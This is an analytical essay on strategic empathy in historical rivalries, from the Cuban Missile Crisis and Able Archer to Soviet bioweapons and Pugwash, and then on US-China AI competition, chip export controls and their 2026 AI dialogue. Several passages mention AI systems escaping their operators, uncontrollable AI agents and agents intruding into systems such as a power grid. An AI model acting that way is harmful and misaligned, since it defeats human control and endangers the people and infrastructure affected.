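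*The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, a History News Network article by a historian who studied the recordings of the meetings, calls it a myth that Kennedy took this advice, answering the private letter and ignoring the public one. Kennedy repeatedly predicted that Khrushchev would return to the subject of Turkey, and he let his advisers try their letter largely to placate them. That evening he sent his brother Robert to see Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Robert Kennedy was to warn that an attack on Cuba was close, promise that the United States would not invade if the missiles left, and add that the Jupiters would also be removed, provided Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next morning.

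Thompson had predicted that Khrushchev would settle without a trade. Since Kennedy offered one, nobody can be sure whether Thompson was right, but some evidence supports him. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records, found that when Dobrynin's report on the Jupiters reached Khrushchev's meeting with his colleagues, he had already told them they must retreat. But Khrushchev also had other reasons to retreat, since American forces were far stronger in the Caribbean and he feared that he was losing control of events.

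Kennedy also engaged in perspective-taking. When Thompson objected that a trade would leave Soviet aircraft and technicians in Cuba, Kennedy replied that American aircraft and technicians would still be in Turkey. He also thought most people would consider Khrushchev's proposal "a very fair trade" and would not understand if he bombed Cuba rather than accept it. He needed no special knowledge of Khrushchev for this, only to recognize that the bases in Cuba and Turkey looked alike to outsiders.

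Thompson's understanding had limits, despite his good personal relationship with Khrushchev. In their farewell conversation, a few months before the crisis, Khrushchev talked at length about Berlin and complained in passing about American bases surrounding the Soviet Union. He deliberately concealed that Soviet ships were already carrying missiles and troops to Cuba, and Thompson did not guess it.

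The secrecy of the trade also distorted what later leaders could learn from the crisis. When Eisenhower asked whether the Soviets had attached any other conditions, President Kennedy said there were none except the promise not to invade. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), has a chapter on the importance of "placing ourselves in the other country's shoes" and presents the plan to ignore the second letter as his own idea. Shaz, in *From the Cuban Missile Crisis to Russia's War in Ukraine*, goes further and credits strategic empathy with saving the world from nuclear war. The tapes support a narrower claim, that understanding Khrushchev helped President Kennedy and Thompson look for terms he could accept. They did this while the United States prepared to attack, and it gave up missiles that the president already considered militarily useless.

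### Able Archer and Reagan's change of view

In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Two months earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was about to station new Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes. According to a popular account, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and Reagan decided to seek better relations once he learned of their fear. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) draws the lesson that a lack of strategic empathy makes accidental war more likely.

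Some of the evidence for a Soviet scare is strong. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe at the time, later wrote that a Soviet air army had gone on alert with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. His account led a presidential advisory board to investigate, and after more than 75 interviews it concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried". The board called it an "especially grave error" to assume that because Americans knew the United States was not going to start a war, Soviet leaders would know it too. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, also reproduces a Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984, which includes a complaint that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations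 for an attack.

Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a study based on archives across the former Warsaw Pact, disputes that NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983 caused a Soviet war scare. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, including the move to nuclear weapons, and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a genuine order. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, when frightened commanders would have been most on guard. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic business. Miles traces most accounts of panic to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain. The KGB warning system that supposedly raised the alarm was still under development, and its designers did not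 settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986.

This is a convincing case that the top Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week, but it is less decisive about everyone below them. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, retired generals may not want to admit that they panicked, and an air force commander in Poland could have been more nervous than the Politburo. Miles accepts that Soviet leaders feared a war by accident. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had warned a visiting American in June 1983 that war might come through miscalculation.

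Reagan's diary shows that he thought Soviet leaders might really fear an American attack. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He also discussed setting up new channels to Moscow. He was still unsure in early 1984, when, according to talking points published by the National Security Archive, he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were putting on an act. In June he wrote that the Soviets were plotting against the United States but that "maybe they are scared of us", and he wanted to meet their leader to find out.

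Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, remembered Reagan's view of Soviet fear differently. He said in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking, and that Americans should not let it affect them either way. Reagan's diary, written at the time, is better evidence than McFarlane's memory five years later, but even there Reagan treats Soviet fear as irrational, since he could not imagine what the Soviets had that anyone would want. He noticed the fear but did not accept that American missiles might give a reasonable person cause for it.

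The CIA did not help change Reagan's mind. In May 1984 its analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent conflict. The following month William Casey, the agency's director, offered a better argument for taking the fear seriously, according to *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013). Casey wrote that bluster required little sacrifice, but that Soviet forces were deploying submarines, delaying troop rotations and no longer helping with the harvest, all at considerable expense. Kydd's account of costly gestures follows the same logic. This evidence cannot establish that the fear was real, however, because a government preparing for a confrontation would take the same steps, and Casey himself introduced the list as evidence of growing Soviet aggressiveness. The next day the analysts who had mainly written the May estimate suggested that he play down his memo. Reagan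 had written his diary entry five days before Casey's memo, so the memo could not have prompted it.

It is hard to establish how much Able Archer contributed. McFarlane recalled in 2009 that the Soviet reaction was on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia that ended on 14 November. Yet Arms Control Wonk (2009) cites an account in which Gordievsky's report on the exercise reached the CIA only "within weeks" of its end, possibly too late to have influenced the diary entry. A television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had already left Reagan "greatly depressed" in October. Miles reports that the National Security Council had also considered Soviet fears before the exercise began, and kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of it to show that it was only a rehearsal.

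### From Reagan's diary to the 1987 treaty

In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in which he imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and finding that they had much in common. Beth Fischer, a political scientist, argues that a growing fear of nuclear war led him to reverse his policy that winter. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* contrasts her thesis with the view that Reagan remained a hardliner and accepted Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions when they came.

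The timing supports the rival view of what led to the treaty, though not of what led to the speech. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when the Pershings began to arrive, and did not return in 1984 despite Reagan's change of tone. New talks opened in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. He and Reagan met in Geneva that November and in Reykjavik in October 1986, where they failed to agree because Gorbachev insisted on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles, and they signed the treaty in December. Its terms were close to those Reagan had proposed in 1981. It eliminated all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

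Gorbachev needed to cut military spending, and the Pershings gave him a good reason to trade. He also saw that the Soviet Union had provoked the threat it complained of. His predecessors had stationed SS-20 missiles within range of Western Europe and seemed surprised when NATO responded with the Pershings. He later called the SS-20 deployment an unforgivable adventure. His view is close to what Booth and Wheeler mean by security dilemma sensibility, though he also had a strong material interest in reaching it.

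Reagan's change of view probably mattered most when the concessions arrived. In April 1987, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger publicly criticised the emerging deal, arguing that it would expose Western Europe to larger Soviet conventional forces. A president who still thought the Soviets were only pretending to be afraid might have agreed with them. Reagan still insisted on verification. The treaty let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants and visit other sites at short notice, and he quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" so often that Gorbachev teased him about it.

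### Smallpox

The two governments had cooperated much earlier against smallpox, with very little trust and no prior improvement in relations. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly in Minneapolis that member countries eradicate the disease everywhere. He quoted Thomas Jefferson, who had predicted in a letter to Edward Jenner, the vaccine's developer, that future nations would know smallpox only from history. The quotation suited an American audience, but the United States was then committed to a campaign against malaria and gave smallpox little money for several years.

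The United States and the Soviet Union both helped eradicate smallpox while they fought on opposite sides of proxy wars and pointed thousands of nuclear warheads at each other. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against the disease in 1967, when it was still killing perhaps two million people a year, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which kept its strength in hot countries. The United States provided money and specialists and ran a large programme in West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

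Henderson got on well with his Soviet counterparts, which helped to keep the vaccine coming. But cooperation required very little understanding between the two governments, because neither put itself at risk by helping. If the United States had stopped paying, the Soviet vaccine would still have protected the people who received it. The Soviet Union also had its own reason to give vaccine away, since travellers kept bringing the disease in, including to Moscow. The United States had been spending roughly $150 million a year to keep the disease out, while the whole campaign from 1967 cost about $300 million. In terms of the AI game, each side did better by contributing, whatever the other did, so neither had to estimate p.

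Verification was also easier than in arms control. International commissions searched for cases for at least two years after a country reported its last one, and a government gained nothing by hiding an outbreak from neighbours who were vaccinating anyway. The case therefore shows that hostile governments can work together on a shared danger without first understanding or trusting each other. It provides much less evidence about dangers such as nuclear war, where a government's precautions can leave it weaker than its rival.

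### The secret biological weapons programme

While Soviet factories were producing vaccine for the campaign, Soviet military scientists were developing smallpox as a weapon. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme who emigrated to the United States in 1992, they used a particularly virulent strain that a Soviet medical team helping with eradication in India had brought back in 1967.

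Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. He and his advisers thought these weapons were of little military use to a country that had nuclear ones, and that renouncing them might discourage other countries from acquiring them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then sponsored a convention banning biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It provided for no inspections, but a government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

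The Soviet programme grew after the convention and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of it worked through Biopreparat, an organisation created in the early 1970s that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Britain and the United States learned the true scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

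American officials had made the familiar mistake of assuming that the Soviet leadership would see biological weapons as they did. Some Soviet officials made the opposite mistake. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States had kept a secret programme and that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation, expecting to find evidence. He found abandoned or converted buildings and concluded that there was no programme. He had a motive to say so, having just changed sides, and other members of the delegation reported finding grounds for suspicion. If he was telling the truth, Nixon's renunciation, a large unilateral gesture of the kind Osgood recommended, had failed to convince even experts for 22 years because they could not check whether it was real.

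A better understanding of Soviet thinking could have helped. The United States might have opened its former weapons plants in the 1970s if it had known that Soviet scientists expected to be cheated. It might also have refused a treaty without inspections had it realised that Soviet generals still valued the weapons. Neither step would have been certain to work. If fear drove the programme, openness might have removed the excuse for it, but a government that wanted the weapons for their own sake would have continued.

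Inspections would also have had limits, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts had cleaned equipment and invented cover stories. The visitors still saw enough, including a chamber for testing explosives, to be sure something was wrong. Hiding such evidence from inspectors for 15 years would have been harder than hiding it for a few days.

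### Pugwash

The governments that signed these agreements could also draw on unofficial talks. The best-known are the Pugwash conferences, which began in July 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting two years earlier, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project, organised the conferences for many years. Scientists and former officials now hold similar talks about AI.

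Pugwash invites people as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. They meet in private and may use what they hear but not attribute it to anyone. Small working groups discuss technical problems, such as how to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and nobody has to defend an official position or sign anything. A scientist can therefore try out an idea that a diplomat would need permission to mention and, if it seems promising, take it home to officials she knows. Several American participants advised presidents. The Soviet participants travelled with official approval and reported on what they heard. This limited how freely they could speak, but it also gave their colleagues a way to reach Moscow.

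Documents show that ideas from meetings between scientists did reach political leaders. In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect secret underground tests. Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations in a letter to Kennedy that December. Both leaders took the idea seriously, but Khrushchev would allow only two or three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted at least eight. They did not resolve this disagreement, so the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

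The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the strongest case for the scientists' influence on policy. American scientists argued at Pugwash in 1964 that missile defences would only make each side build more missiles. Many of their Soviet colleagues found this strange, and so did the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who told Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara in 1967 that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the treaty. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who interviewed participants and studied Soviet sources, credits the scientists with much of the change. But Soviet leaders also had good reasons to limit missile defences on both sides, because their own system around Moscow was working badly and the United States had begun building one. The scientists probably gave Soviet leaders the argument for a limit, and these circumstances probably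 made them willing to accept it.

People outside government can also produce evidence, which is more useful than another opinion. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American scientists were operating equipment there within months. Their presence disproved the common claim that the Soviet Union would never allow foreign monitors near its test sites, though it did not bring about a test ban.

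The same trust between scientists can lead them to accept false information. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and presented the contaminated meat story about Sverdlovsk to American experts. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist long active in arms control who had helped arrange the visit, found it plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to Sverdlovsk that disproved the story by mapping where the victims had been and showing that nearly all were downwind of the military plant.

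### Kelman's workshops

Pugwash relies on a shared technical problem to keep rivals talking. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, designed a method for conflicts in which the relationship itself is the problem. He based the method on the work of John Burton, a former Australian diplomat, and from the 1970s used it mostly with Israelis and Palestinians. A typical workshop brought three to six people from each side to a university for a few days. The participants were usually politically influential but not in government, such as members of parliament, journalists, academics and retired officers. Each side first met the organisers separately.

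The participants agreed not to reveal who had said what. Kelman asked them to talk to each other and not to an imagined audience at home, and to analyse the conflict instead of arguing over who was to blame. They did not have to reach an agreement, and the organisers did not propose solutions. Each side described its needs and fears until the other could state them in a way the speakers accepted. They looked together for arrangements that would meet both sets of needs only after both sides had done this. They finished by discussing the political obstacles each side faced at home.

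This procedure has several features that worked well in the experiments. Participants ask what the other side thinks instead of imagining it, listen and summarise as Bruneau and Saxe's participants did, and work on a joint task. Their understanding is also easy to check, because a Palestinian can immediately correct an Israeli who misstates a Palestinian's fear.

A workshop aims to change its participants' minds and, through them, to influence governments, but these aims are in tension. People close to power can pass ideas to leaders but are careful about what they say, while outsiders can speak freely but have fewer people to tell. Participants who change their minds return to colleagues who have not, and risk losing their standing if they seem too sympathetic to the enemy. Kelman invited people near the edge of government partly to balance these problems.

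Several Palestinian members of a workshop that Kelman and Nadim Rouhana ran from 1990 to 1993 joined the official negotiations that began in 1991, and some Israeli participants later held government posts. Kelman claimed that the workshops had contributed people, ideas and a better political atmosphere to the Oslo agreement of 1993, but not that they had caused it. The claim is reasonable, though most of the evidence comes from organisers and participants. Some participants would probably have become negotiators anyway, because people who agree to attend such meetings are already unusual.

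The secret talks in Norway that led to the agreement also began unofficially, between two Israeli academics and representatives of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). They became important only when the Israeli government took them over. By then the PLO was short of money and allies because it had supported Iraq in the Gulf War, and Israeli voters had elected Yitzhak Rabin, who had promised progress towards an agreement. Neither side had suddenly come to understand the other. After 2000 the peace process collapsed into violence, and many people who understood each other well could not prevent it.

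### What the cases can support

Most of these cases are famous because they ended well or because someone hoped to learn from them. Suppose that leaders understood their rivals well in 60 of 100 dangerous crises, and that 90 per cent of crises ended without war whether or not leaders had that understanding. A historian who studied only the peaceful endings would find 54 in which a leader had understood the rival. She could write a persuasive account of each, although understanding had made no difference to any of them. To discover this, she would need to compare them with the wars and with the 36 peaceful endings in which leaders had not understood their rivals well.

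During Able Archer, a good outcome may have come about without perspective-taking. The presidential board praised Perroots and other officers for not responding to the Soviet alert, but thought they had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean. Perroots's decision shows that a crisis can pass without anyone reading the other side correctly. It does not refute Baker's claim that easing a security dilemma takes empathy, since avoiding a dangerous step differs from improving a relationship.

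Smallpox eradication and the Soviet biological weapons programme provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they involved the same two governments, the same years and the same virus. The Soviet Union cooperated where it gained from doing so and had no reason to cheat, and it cheated where the rewards seemed large and nobody could check. Incentives and verification can explain that contrast, but differences in leadership, ideology or mutual understanding cannot. The comparison is imperfect because health officials ran the eradication programme and the armed forces ran the weapons programme. The 1987 treaty also fits the pattern of incentives and verification, although Gorbachev's arrival makes it impossible to say how much the inspections contributed.

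The cases support some parts of White's causal chain much better than others. Reagan's diary shows that a leader can come to see that a rival may be afraid, even when his own analysts disagree. But Reagan largely did not see his own side's part in that fear. Gorbachev saw his side's part in the case of the SS-20s, and Kennedy came close when he compared Turkey with Cuba. All three then made or explored offers that they might not otherwise have considered, though each also had other reasons to do so.

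The evidence is weakest on whether a rival will recognise reassurance. Alibek's colleagues took Nixon's renunciation for a trick, and Reagan's speech about Ivan and Anya brought no Soviet concession. Khrushchev did respond to the promise about the Jupiter missiles, but it came with a threat of attack and gave him something he had asked for. In the nuclear cases, agreement also depended on the rival having a reason to want it. Khrushchev faced a war he would probably have lost, and Gorbachev could not repair the Soviet economy while paying for the arms race.

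## The United States and China on AI

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and an accident in either country could harm both. In July 2025 their governments published their goals for AI within three days of each other. On 23 July the Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan, which describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. The administration expected the country with the largest AI industry to set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. It therefore wanted to cut regulation, build data centres quickly, keep advanced chips from adversaries and counter Chinese influence in international AI bodies. It also proposed testing whether powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

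On 26 July Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He complained of a shortage of chips and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Each country's position suits its own interests, since China is behind in chips and would gain if others shared theirs, while the United States is ahead and would lose by sharing.

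The leaders have since kept to these positions. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump in September 2026 that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and that AI must stay under human control. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump thought China wanted to stop American progress and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. An American who knew only these statements might conclude that Xi was more worried than Trump, or that he was trying to slow down a competitor, and both could be true.

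The two governments can use the same words and mean different things. In its fact sheet on the September summit, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and the Chinese government uses the same phrase. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, says that respect includes respecting the other side's development path and core interests. He could easily argue that a ban on selling chips to China breaks this promise, while the Americans who agreed to the phrase may not have been thinking about chips.

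### Chips as defence and as containment

In October 2022, Joe Biden's Commerce Department stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to anyone in China without a licence. It also restricted sales of the machines that make them. American officials said that the chips that train a chatbot can also help to design weapons or break into computer networks, and that the Chinese government encourages civilian firms to share technology with its armed forces. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in April 2023 that these were tailored measures and "not, as Beijing says, a 'technology blockade'". He evidently knew how the controls looked to the Chinese government. In March 2023, Xi Jinping had accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression".

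Good evidence supports the Chinese reading. Three weeks before the controls came out, Sullivan said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A country that only wanted to deny China a particular weapon would not need the largest possible lead. The controls also apply to Chinese universities and hospitals, not just the army.

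Evidence also supports the American reading. The controls covered only chips above set levels of performance, and trade in most other goods continued. In 2022 the two countries traded about $690 billion of goods, a record. If the United States had wanted to stop China growing richer, it would have restricted far more than chips.

The two readings are compatible, because nobody can reliably separate civilian from military computing. A data centre that trains a model for hospitals this month can train one for the navy next month. American officials therefore can't hold back the Chinese armed forces without also holding back Chinese industry, which a Chinese minister would see as containment whatever the motive. This makes chips a harder case than missile interceptors. An interceptor harms Russia only if there is a war, so convincing the Russians that there will be no attack would remove most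 of their objection. Chip controls, when they work, harm China even in peacetime, so Xi would still want them lifted if an American president convinced him that the motives were purely defensive.

Donald Trump then made the policy harder to interpret. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent. A government that thought these chips would endanger it, or that was determined to keep China down, should not have allowed their sale for a share of the revenue. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the controls were negotiable.

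In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, defended sales of the H20 chip to China against Americans who thought them too generous. He said on television that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to the Financial Times, Chinese leaders found his comments insulting, and regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. The regulators may have wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips anyway, so Lutnick probably did not create the policy. But he gave its supporters a strong argument, which he could have avoided by considering how his words would sound in Beijing.

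That autumn the two governments went through something close to a spiral. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need licences for products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, minerals that chips and motors require. Chinese officials called this a matter of national security, while Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called it a "power grab". Trump threatened a further tariff of 100 per cent. On 30 October he met Xi in South Korea, and both sides suspended their newest measures for a year. By then each government had learned how badly the other could hurt it, but neither had come to accept the other's account of its motives.

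The pattern has continued in 2026. In July an unnamed source complained to Axios that China was using measures that "seek to deter lawful U.S. national security actions" (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). Beijing would see those measures as a way to deter containment. On 16 November, after allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia, which China calls groundless, the U.S. Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day.

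### Is China racing for superintelligence?

American arguments for developing AI quickly often rest on the belief that China is racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Commission member Jacob Helberg said China was racing towards AGI.

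Chinese policy documents give this limited support. After a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. Later documents are mostly about putting AI to use. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI development should be oriented towards applications, and called for systems to monitor AI's risks and respond to emergencies. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI devices and agents by people and firms of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets without building anything close to superintelligence.

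Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a first step and that the final goal was superintelligence. But Alibaba had by then announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft had planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres in a single year.

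Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, however, when American controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the best chips. If the controls work, China will appear not to be racing, whether or not it wants to. An American analyst would learn more from how the Chinese government used the computing power it had, for example whether it concentrated chips in one or two laboratories or spread them among factories and city governments.

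Specialists disagree about China's AI ambitions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was thin, and that talk of such a race could bring one about. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University take China's interest in AGI seriously. They think Americans overlook it because Chinese scientists are also pursuing AGI by other routes, such as systems modelled on the brain and robots that learn from the physical world. The available documents support the claim that Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, but not the claim that the state had organised a national race for it by 2025. That could change quickly, because a government that sees its rival racing has a reason to start, and the Chinese state can redirect its companies faster than the American government can.

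Correcting the American belief would also do less than Ó hÉigeartaigh might hope. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game, an American president who learned that China was not racing would see only a chance to win.

### The "But China!" argument

When someone proposes slowing or regulating AI, the standard reply is that China would go ahead anyway. Robert Wright calls this reply "But China!" He thinks it treats China's behavior as fixed, when American policy helps determine it. If the United States tries to cripple China's AI industry, Chinese leaders will be less willing to discuss limits, and Americans will then cite their refusal as proof that talking was useless. Wright also thinks winning the AI race would not remove the main dangers. An engineered virus or an AI system that escapes its operators could come from any country, so Americans would need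 Chinese cooperation even if they were years ahead.

The second point is stronger than the first because it holds even if Chinese leaders are as ambitious as the hawks believe. They would not want terrorists to have an engineered virus either. The first point depends on how Chinese leaders would have behaved if the United States had never imposed the controls, which nobody knows. China had been trying to make its own advanced chips since well before 2022, so it would have competed anyway. Wright could more easily defend the narrower claim that the controls have made an agreement harder to reach.

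Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues instead that the controls work and that the United States should keep them. In December 2025 he estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and about 2 per cent in 2027. If he is right, selling Nvidia's chips to China would give away an advantage in computing power that China could not soon match on its own. According to the American broadcaster VOA, he also says that China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

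In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), an interview from the May summit in Beijing, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could talk about AI safety because "we are in the lead". This makes some sense, since a government that is ahead can pause for a safety test without falling behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. A rival with no hope of winning might also prefer a treaty to a race.

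But the lead makes the United States safer only if Americans use some of it to take precautions. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president who thinks this way will never consider the lead large enough to give up any of it for safety.

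The history of nuclear weapons also gives some reason to doubt Bessent's view. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it offered to place atomic energy under international control and to give up its bombs once inspections were in place. Soviet leaders refused, since the plan would have stopped their programme while the Americans still had theirs. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. This is only one case, and Stalin might have refused any offer, but it suggests that a country well behind may see an agreement as a way to keep it behind. Chinese leaders could see a limit on AI the same way while American companies have most of the chips.

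### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and said beforehand that their controls on technology were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation, led by a diplomat responsible for relations with North America, wanted to discuss those controls. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American "restrictions and suppression". The two sides did not meet again in this format before Biden left office.

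More technical experts in the Chinese delegation might have improved the conversation, but each side seems to have understood quite well what the other wanted. The Americans did not want to trade chips for a discussion of safety, and the Chinese had little reason to discuss it without getting something in return.

Six months later, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement that people and not AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had each already promised to keep a human in control of such decisions, and in May an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Biden and Xi reached the agreement even though China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July over American weapons sales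 to Taiwan.

The statement also required little of either leader. Neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war, and neither accepted inspections or changed his forces. By Kydd's standard, a promise that requires so little is no evidence of good intentions. The statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still give a president a false warning of incoming missiles.

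### A dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their summit in Washington in September 2026, and announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and places the next exchange in November. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole technology, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term.

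The Chinese foreign ministry gave a careful response, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, that China "respects the US side's wording". This neither accepts the new term nor contradicts Trump's claim that Xi liked it. In a small act of strategic empathy, someone in the ministry had worked out what mattered to Trump and given him as much of it as possible without conceding anything or changing a word of the Chinese text.

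Terminology may still cause confusion. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for machines that do not yet exist. If Trump's negotiators use it for every AI system, a Chinese official told that the Americans want to discuss "superintelligence risks" could reasonably ask whether they mean loss of control over a future machine or fraud with a current chatbot.

The incident channel has more practical value. Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government gains if the other fails to contain these dangers, which are easy to imagine after the intrusions by AI agents earlier in 2026. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, it would look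 to Chinese officials like an attack from the United States. A prompt call might persuade them that it was an accident, if they had some reason to believe the caller.

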